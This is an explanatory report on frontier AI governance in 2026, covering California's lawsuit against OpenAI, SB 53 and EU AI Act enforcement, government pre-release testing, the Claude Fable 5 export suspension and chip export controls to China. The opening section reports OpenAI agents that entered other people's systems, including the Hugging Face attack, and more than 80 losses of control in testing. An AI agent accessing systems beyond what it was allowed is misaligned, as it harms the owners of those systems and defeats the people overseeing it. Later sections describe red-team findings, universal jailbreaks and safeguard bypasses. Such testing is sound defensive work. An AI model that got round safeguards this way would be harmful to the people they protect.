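On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two much older laws, against unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than on SB 53. It alleges under the unfair competition law that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers the community at large.

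California could still use a violation of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim, because the state's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. Bonta does accuse OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies. But California could probably have brought much the same case without SB 53, because a company can deceive the public about its safeguards whether or not a statute requires it to have a framework.

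The complaint also suggests that SB 53 has not given the state a full picture of what goes wrong inside OpenAI. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If developers had been required to report such incidents as they happened, he would have had less need to ask. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

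OpenAI rejects the accusations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI also denies stonewalling, saying it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

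Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, it would take 200 violations to reach the $1 million that a single breach of SB 53 can cost. The court order therefore matters far more than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require OpenAI to improve its monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial might produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent both the order and the fuller account.

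IBTimes UK reported that the case was still only allegations the day after Bonta filed it. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that he was still publicising the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November. It is too early to say that the lawsuit has changed anything at OpenAI, which had introduced its main safeguards and resumed training weeks before.

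### What a violation costs

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion, about what Anthropic was reportedly approaching in early 2026, takes in that much every 26 minutes. The largest European fine for the same company would be 3% of its annual revenue, or $600 million, which is about 11 days of revenue.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

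$$p \times F > G$$

where *p* is the probability of having to pay, *F* is the size of the fine and *G* is what the company gains from the violation. Suppose that skipping a required assessment lets this company release a model a week early, and that the early release is worth 1% of a week's revenue, or $3.8 million. (The 1% is an invented figure.) A fine of $1 million would not deter it even if the fine were certain. The $10 million maximum in the earlier version of SB 53 would deter it if the chance of paying were above 38%. A fine of $600 million would need a chance of only about 0.6%.

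This comparison makes SB 53 look somewhat weaker than it is. The penalty applies to each violation, and if each missing tier counted separately, OpenAI's three releases with four tiers each would amount to 12 violations and up to $12 million in penalties. No court has decided how to count violations. A finding that a company had broken a safety law could also drive away customers, alarm investors and help anyone else who wanted to sue. The European figure of $600 million is a maximum, and a regulator that has never used its power to fine may start well below it.

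Neither regime appears to have produced a fine by late November 2026, though the only evidence is an absence of reports, not an official statement. The Commission had held its power to fine for less than four months. The threat of a fine can change behaviour before one is imposed, as the timing of OpenAI's compliance framework suggests. Researchers could use Europe's higher maximum fine to test whether the amount matters. If it does, developers should take more care over duties that exist only in the European code, such as outside evaluation, than over those that exist only in California's law.

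### The AI Act on Hugging Face

The most systematic evidence on how developers have responded to the AI Act covers a much wider group than the frontier companies. In November 2026, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold searched the public models, datasets and demonstration programs on Hugging Face for references to the Act (*Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). The search covered about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe each item), one million discussions and 73 million commits (records of changes). Two people then read the 3,332 matches to remove false ones, which came most often from the abbreviation "AIA", also the code for the Arosi language.

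They found 1,394 cards that mention the Act, or about one in 3,000, along with 41 discussions and 132 commits. In roughly four out of five of these cards, the owner only claimed to comply or stated who was responsible for complying, often in a sentence or two. Few owners explained how they complied. Users alleged violations of the Act in 15 discussions, but a single user had started 10 of them.

These figures don't measure compliance. A developer can publish a summary of its training data without naming the law that requires it, or can name the law and do nothing else. The Act probably imposes few duties on many of the repositories, because they aren't general-purpose models or because the partial exemption for open-source models covers them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also used a single snapshot from September 2026 and did not analyse change over time, so their study cannot show whether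 the Act had an effect.

Before the duties for general-purpose models began, Liang and colleagues found that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a model card. By September 2026 the share was 66%. The comparison is very rough because the two studies used different methods, and the newer one counted even nearly empty cards. Only about one card in 2,000 mentions the Act, so there is little reason to credit the law with the increase.

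One case comes closer to showing a change in conduct. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, announced that it had retired them. It said it did this partly to prepare for the AI Act's 2026 requirements and partly to simplify its range of models. But it gave up little by retiring outdated products, and the Act may have affected only the timing.

Discussions and commits are dated, so researchers could use the same data to count references to the Act month by month, before and after August 2025 and August 2026. A better test would check whether models covered by the Act gained training-data summaries and copyright policies faster than datasets and programs it doesn't cover, whether or not they mention the Act. This kind of comparison is missing for SB 53.

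### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has had a clearer effect on other legislatures than on developers. It inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to put the law into practice. The report's contributors know the law well, but not all are detached from it, since several have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports.

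Kodama and Chen call New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, "quite similar" to SB 53, although it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. New York's legislature passed a first version in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so California can't have given New York the idea of regulating frontier developers. SB 53 more likely influenced the RAISE Act's final wording.

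This is a change in what states do, and it may matter to developers mainly because it makes the rules harder to avoid or repeal. It also repeats SB 53's central weakness, since companies in New York will still write most of the standard the state judges them by. The 72-hour deadline is an exception, because it is the same for every company and officials can easily check whether a company met it.

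## Government testing and orders on model access

Under SB 53 and the European code, developers mostly test their own models or choose who does. AISI and CAISI run their own tests, but only if the developer agrees, and neither can stop a release. In June 2026, a binding order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5, one of its two newest models, offline for 18 days.

### What the agreements provide

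By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five American developers, not including Meta. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones that month, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and had renegotiated their terms to suit the Trump administration's AI policy.

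A developer gives CAISI access to a model before public release, often in a version with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure what the model can do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and drive "voluntary product improvements". Because these improvements are voluntary, the developer decides whether and when to fix a fault. Unlike the European code, the announcement mentions no minimum time between access and release.

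AISI works on similar terms. Beaumont (2025), then its director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Some of its access goes well beyond what a paying customer gets. For a project on biological misuse that began in May 2025, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on what counts as misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests. OpenAI switched off some defences during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that AISI could examine the others separately.

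### From a finding to a repair

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the best-documented repair, which followed CAISI's work on ChatGPT agent in July 2025. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the version already on sale, and found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using and to pose as the user on other websites.

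CAISI's testers at first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They kept working and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Because the fix followed so quickly, the report very likely prompted it.

AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted longer, from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says some of them led it to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, or retrain its classifiers. It doesn't say how many of the weaknesses it fixed or how long the repairs took.

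Anthropic apparently made a larger change, restructuring its whole safeguard system instead of patching it. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, government testers had found several ways around the protections on its Claude models, including a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past a model's safeguards) serious enough to prompt the restructuring.

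| Work | Weaknesses reported | Response | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT agent | 2 | OpenAI fixed both | One business day |
| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | More than a dozen reports | OpenAI made fixes in response to some | Not published |
| CAISI and AISI on Claude | Several attacks and a universal jailbreak | Anthropic restructured its safeguards | Not published |

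### Would the companies have found the faults anyway?

Everyone who describes this work benefits from its success. The companies can present themselves as responsible, and the institutes can justify their budgets. The accounts aren't independent of each other. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' posts for details, and CyberScoop based its article largely on the same posts. None of the accounts lists a fault that a company chose not to fix. Because testing is voluntary, the institutes see only the models and safeguards that developers agree to show them, which may be the ones in the best condition.

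The case that testing had a real effect is strongest for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's internal testing had missed both flaws by the time the product went on sale. Its staff or an outside researcher might have found them a month later, so CAISI brought the repair forward by an unknown period, during which an attacker could have found them first. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers initially dismissed the flaws as useless, which would make CAISI's persistence look even more valuable, but OpenAI's own post attributes that view to CAISI.

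The improvements in biological safeguards are harder to credit to AISI. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on them and worked with other outside partners, any of whom might have found the same weaknesses. OpenAI also says that AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for attackers to find without AISI's special access and expertise. Fixing these failures is sensible, but it reduces the risk less than fixing ones an outsider could find by chance.

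Developers could settle much of this by publishing how many of an institute's findings their own testers had already made. The overlap would even give a rough estimate of how many faults remain, by a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If a company's testers find $n_1$ faults, an institute finds $n_2$, and $m$ faults are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

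If the company finds 30 faults and the institute finds 12 (these figures are invented), the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate the total. If nine faults are on both lists, the institute has added three, and the estimated total is 40, of which the two teams have found 33. If only two are on both lists, the institute has added ten, and the estimated total is 180, most of them undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

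### How long safeguards hold out

AISI has also measured whether safeguards are getting stronger. In April 2024 it tested models then on the market and found that even "basic" jailbreaks defeated their safeguards, according to AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By December 2025, its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes for the previous generation of models, an increase of roughly 40 times, according to UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

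After a 40-fold increase, a safeguard that used to last ten minutes would last six hours and 40 minutes, which is still less than a long working day for a skilled team. But an ordinary criminal would probably need more time than AISI's specialists, especially if the specialists had the kind of inside access that OpenAI described. Near the end of AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards, its testers set off so many warnings while developing an attack that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

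AISI found that protection still varied between companies, so the least protected model on the market may matter more than the best protected one. If one company's safeguards take seven hours to break and those on an equally capable rival take ten minutes, an attacker who tries both needs only ten minutes. Better safeguards at the most careful companies therefore reduce the risk only to the extent that their models can do things that less protected models can't.

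The figures also don't show that government testing caused the improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stronger biological safeguards in 2025 because their models were approaching the thresholds in their own frameworks. AISI's attacks probably improved those safeguards, but nobody has published a figure for how much. AISI may have the data for a fairer test, which could compare companies that worked closely with it against companies that didn't, before and after the work began. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the government's summary doesn't name the companies.

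Anthropic said on 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. By then the public had been able to use the model for only three days, so most would-be attackers had had little time to try.

### Testing without a veto

Neither OpenAI's post nor Beaumont's review mentions a release that a company delayed or cancelled because of an institute's findings. Both companies and institutes would have reason to publicise such a case, because it would make the company look careful and the institute useful. Their silence suggests that it has happened rarely, if at all. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-5.6 to allow time for a government assessment, so that release was not a response to a known result.

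Developers disagree about whether a government tester should be able to stop a release. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not have blocked a model under this plan, and that a company could have released its model if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests.

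AISI cannot require developers to give it access to a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. AISI therefore appears to have missed its usual opportunity to test them before release.

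Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, explaining that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models. The British government said AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies. Even so, a White House request seems to have been enough to interrupt the testing, and AISI had no legal right to the models.

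### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see failed tests, training plans and staff disagreements that a government institute might never learn about.

METR has conducted a study inside Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, a pilot review of OpenAI's systems. Anthropic reportedly redacted key evidence from the study. The two projects are not enough to show that either company has kept its promise. To judge that, outsiders would need to know when the evaluators started, which systems they can examine, and whether they can publish a damaging finding without the company's permission.

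### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its testing provisions cover only cyberattacks, and participation is voluntary for developers. The order requires several agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyberattack capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

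A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still meet the terms. The order also states that its section on testing does not authorise any compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new models.

The White House finalised the details of this voluntary scheme by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not published them on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Because the tests are classified and the rules are unpublished, outsiders have little chance of learning whether the order has changed what any developer does. Pre-release testing was also well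 established before Trump signed the order, since CAISI had already completed its 40 evaluations.

The order may have had more effect on who sees a model first. Under it, the US government is expected to examine a covered model before other trusted partners do, and the White House's request about AISI followed the same sequence. But a US official described that sequence as existing policy for every new frontier model.

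### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The ban on compulsory licences covers only what agencies do under that section of the executive order. It doesn't remove powers that Congress has given them elsewhere, and ten days later the Commerce Department claimed to be using one of those powers.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
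| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets selected partners use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to partners at the government's request |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to the public |

The government imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for particular transactions. The department often sends such letters to chip exporters but had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government did not publish the letter at the time. News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report,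 quotes it as requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". That included foreigners living in the United States, some of them Anthropic's own employees.

The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when goods or software might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by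 the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Both grounds are open to challenge. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to.

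The letter nevertheless explains the suspension. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well, although the letter did not require that. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days earlier, considered the reported problem minor, and brought the model back the day after the controls ended. It is very unlikely that it would have withdrawn its new product worldwide without the letter. This is much stronger evidence that a government changed a costly decision than anything from the voluntary agreements.

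It is much less clear whether the suspension made anyone safer. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models and reported that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every one it tried could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the Commerce Department published no evidence against it. Four members of Congress from both parties asked the department whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether it had sought a voluntary fix first, in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of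 Representative Liccardo, 2026).

In response to the episode, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for their research. It had been giving US agencies models to test for nearly two years, so part of this was not new, but it made the promises while the restrictions were in force or on the day they ended. Lutnick wrote in the 26 June letter easing the rule for Mythos 5 that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's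 Mythos* (2026). Pressure from the order probably helped secure at least some of the additional access.

It may have influenced OpenAI too. On the same day, the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it did not release the model to the wider public for 13 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says the government requested this, and OpenAI presented it as a short-term step towards wider availability. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen a competitor lose its newest product within hours, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

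In August five senators complained that the administration's approach was opaque and unpredictable, and warned that it could push customers towards Chinese models. They noted in their letter that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), but this is weak evidence that any customers switched. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model while an export control is possible, and how officials record these requests. Those records would help show whether OpenAI and other developers have been cooperating freely or to avoid an order like the one imposed on Anthropic.

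## Chip export controls and China's supply of computing power

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, it borrowed a tool from its controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the United States had banned the sale to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, or better. A developer needs tens of thousands of AI chips to train a frontier model, so a shortage can limit what it builds regardless of what it has promised. The controls have changed several times since:

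| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans the A100 and better chips, and restricts advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Bans the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that leading AI chips need |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market |
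| January 2026 | Lets exporters apply to sell the more powerful H200, under conditions |
| November 2026 | Covers foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

The first version of the export controls restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, Nvidia responded by making chips with slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed, and sold about 237,500 of them to Chinese customers in a year. Any large effect on China's computing power therefore probably began only after October 2023.

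The stated aims of the controls are mainly military and competitive. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) describes the goal as maximising the US lead in AI by hindering China's ability to develop or run models at scale. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, said it needed its November rule to stop others from using sensitive technology against US national security. Neither mentions accidents, or criminals who get a chatbot's help with a weapon, and a government that cared only about winning a military competition could adopt the same rules. The controls count as frontier-risk governance only insofar as they keep some actors from getting the most dangerous models, or delay their access long enough for others to prepare.

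To reduce catastrophic risk, the controls would have to leave China with fewer chips, and so less computing power, than it would otherwise have had. The shortage would have to delay or weaken Chinese models, and this would have to make a catastrophe less likely. There is a good deal of evidence on China's chip supply, some on its models, and almost none on the risk.

### Adding up the chips

Analysts have to estimate China's computing power from company accounts, court cases and news reports. To compare different chips, they usually count in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers bought count as only 224,000 H100s. The measure ignores memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a model for its customers. Judged by memory, the H20 is arguably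 better than the H100.

In spring 2026 ChinaTalk added up four sources of supply:

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
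| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The low and high ends of the range for the total are close to the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones. The true total would lie at either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a 90% range of about 2.2 to 4 million.

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and its main competitor, AMD, are public companies that report their sales. The figure for Chinese companies is also fairly solid, but it overstates what China can make for itself. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, and McGuire writes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses two dies, so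 that would be enough for about 1.5 million chips, more than twice the 650,000 that ChinaTalk counts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Much of China's "domestic" supply therefore consists of foreign parts that Huawei stockpiled or obtained in breach of the controls.

ChinaTalk also published an estimate of how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their work, and it too came to 2.8 million. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the second estimate involves a lot of guesswork, as its author admits, and the first is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

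Customs records offer another check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Excluding rented chips, ChinaTalk's total for China is about 9% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers had produced. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its figures from Epoch AI.

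### How much smuggling goes undetected

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. One of its two methods starts from cases in which prosecutors or journalists have alleged that chips were diverted towards China. These cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. In the other, a Bloomberg investigation suggested that a Singaporean cloud company had imported tens of thousands more chips than it had in its data centres. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

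Epoch AI then allows for undiscovered cases. By analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumes that about 25% of diverted computing power is detected, but treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. For example, if investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Studying the known cases more carefully can't narrow this range much.

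The other method estimates sales on the black market inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It builds on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers operated that year and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips. This method gives a total of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 for the method based on diversion. The two totals should match, because a smuggled chip has to leave legitimate trade and then find a buyer. They roughly do, but both methods rely on some of the same news reports, and estimates this uncertain are likely to overlap anyway.

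A single discovery can change the figures. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 was 240,000 until the Supermicro case became public, and 312,000 afterwards.

Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling even when no one is caught. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the servers behind the $3.2 billion gap had the same mix of chips and the same prices as the diverted Supermicro servers, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have reached China by this route alone.

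### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. ByteDance, for example, rents computing power from a large data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, because BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

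ChinaTalk's least certain figure is its estimate of about one million rented H100-equivalents, because it had to guess how many deals went unreported. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* provides an upper limit, estimating that about nine million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. Chinese customers would have to have rented only about 11% of those to match ChinaTalk's figure.

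ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. This isn't very convincing, since the chips in a training run have to communicate quickly with each other but not with engineers in China. Laws on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. The US government can also still cut off access to rented chips, unlike smuggled ones.

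Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, far below what a frontier training run needs. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so there is no evidence yet of the rule's effects. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If that forecast is even roughly right, the computing power available for these companies to rent was about to grow well beyond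 the equivalent of a million H100s.

### What China would have bought without the controls

The 2.8 million H100-equivalents are $Y_1$, and the effect of the controls depends on $Y_0$, the computing power China would have had without them. Write $s$ for the share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies would have bought, and $D$ for the computing power, in millions, that Chinese chipmakers would have supplied anyway. Then

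$$Y_0 = 20s + D$$

McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If China had kept that share, it would have bought 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents. Assuming that the controls did not hold back Chinese chipmakers overall, $D$ is between zero and 0.9 million, so $Y_0$ is between 4 and 5.9 million. On these assumptions, the controls have cut China's computing power by roughly 30% to 50%.

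The weak point is the assumption that China's share would have stayed the same. US technology companies greatly increased their spending after 2022 and might have outbid Chinese buyers for scarce chips. McGuire says they now invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies would have bought chips in the same proportion without controls, $s$ would be about 12.5% and $Y_0$ would be 2.5 to 3.4 million, so the controls would have had little or no effect on the total.

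McGuire thinks that Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't get the chips. He may well be right, but the companies also earn less. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Revenue also depends partly on having enough chips to serve customers. The estimate depends at least as much on what Chinese companies would have spent if they could buy freely as on the number of smuggled chips, but far fewer people have tried to work out that spending.

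### Huawei's output and the three million H200s

The controls on equipment and memory are easier to credit with an effect, because Huawei has changed its products in ways that a company with free access to suppliers would probably avoid. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has less processing power than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei made the dies smaller because it now relies much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer whose less mature process would leave too many large dies defective. One version of the chip also appears to use slower memory, because high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China.

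Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of the roughly 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship. Memory is the main obstacle. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips, and most of the others use slower memory, old foreign stockpiles or smuggled parts. SMIC probably has the capacity to make more computing dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that Huawei could get millions of dies from less than half of SMIC's advanced production lines. The December 2024 restriction on memory may therefore now limit Huawei more than the better-known rules on chipmaking machines.

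In December 2025 McGuire claimed that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. His calculation is sound, because Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of the H200, and matching three million H200s would therefore take around six million Ascend 950s. Even in his "aggressive" scenario, Huawei makes only four million in 2027.

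But his forecasts of Huawei's output were too low. He treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as an extreme assumption, twice the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia's lead is so large.

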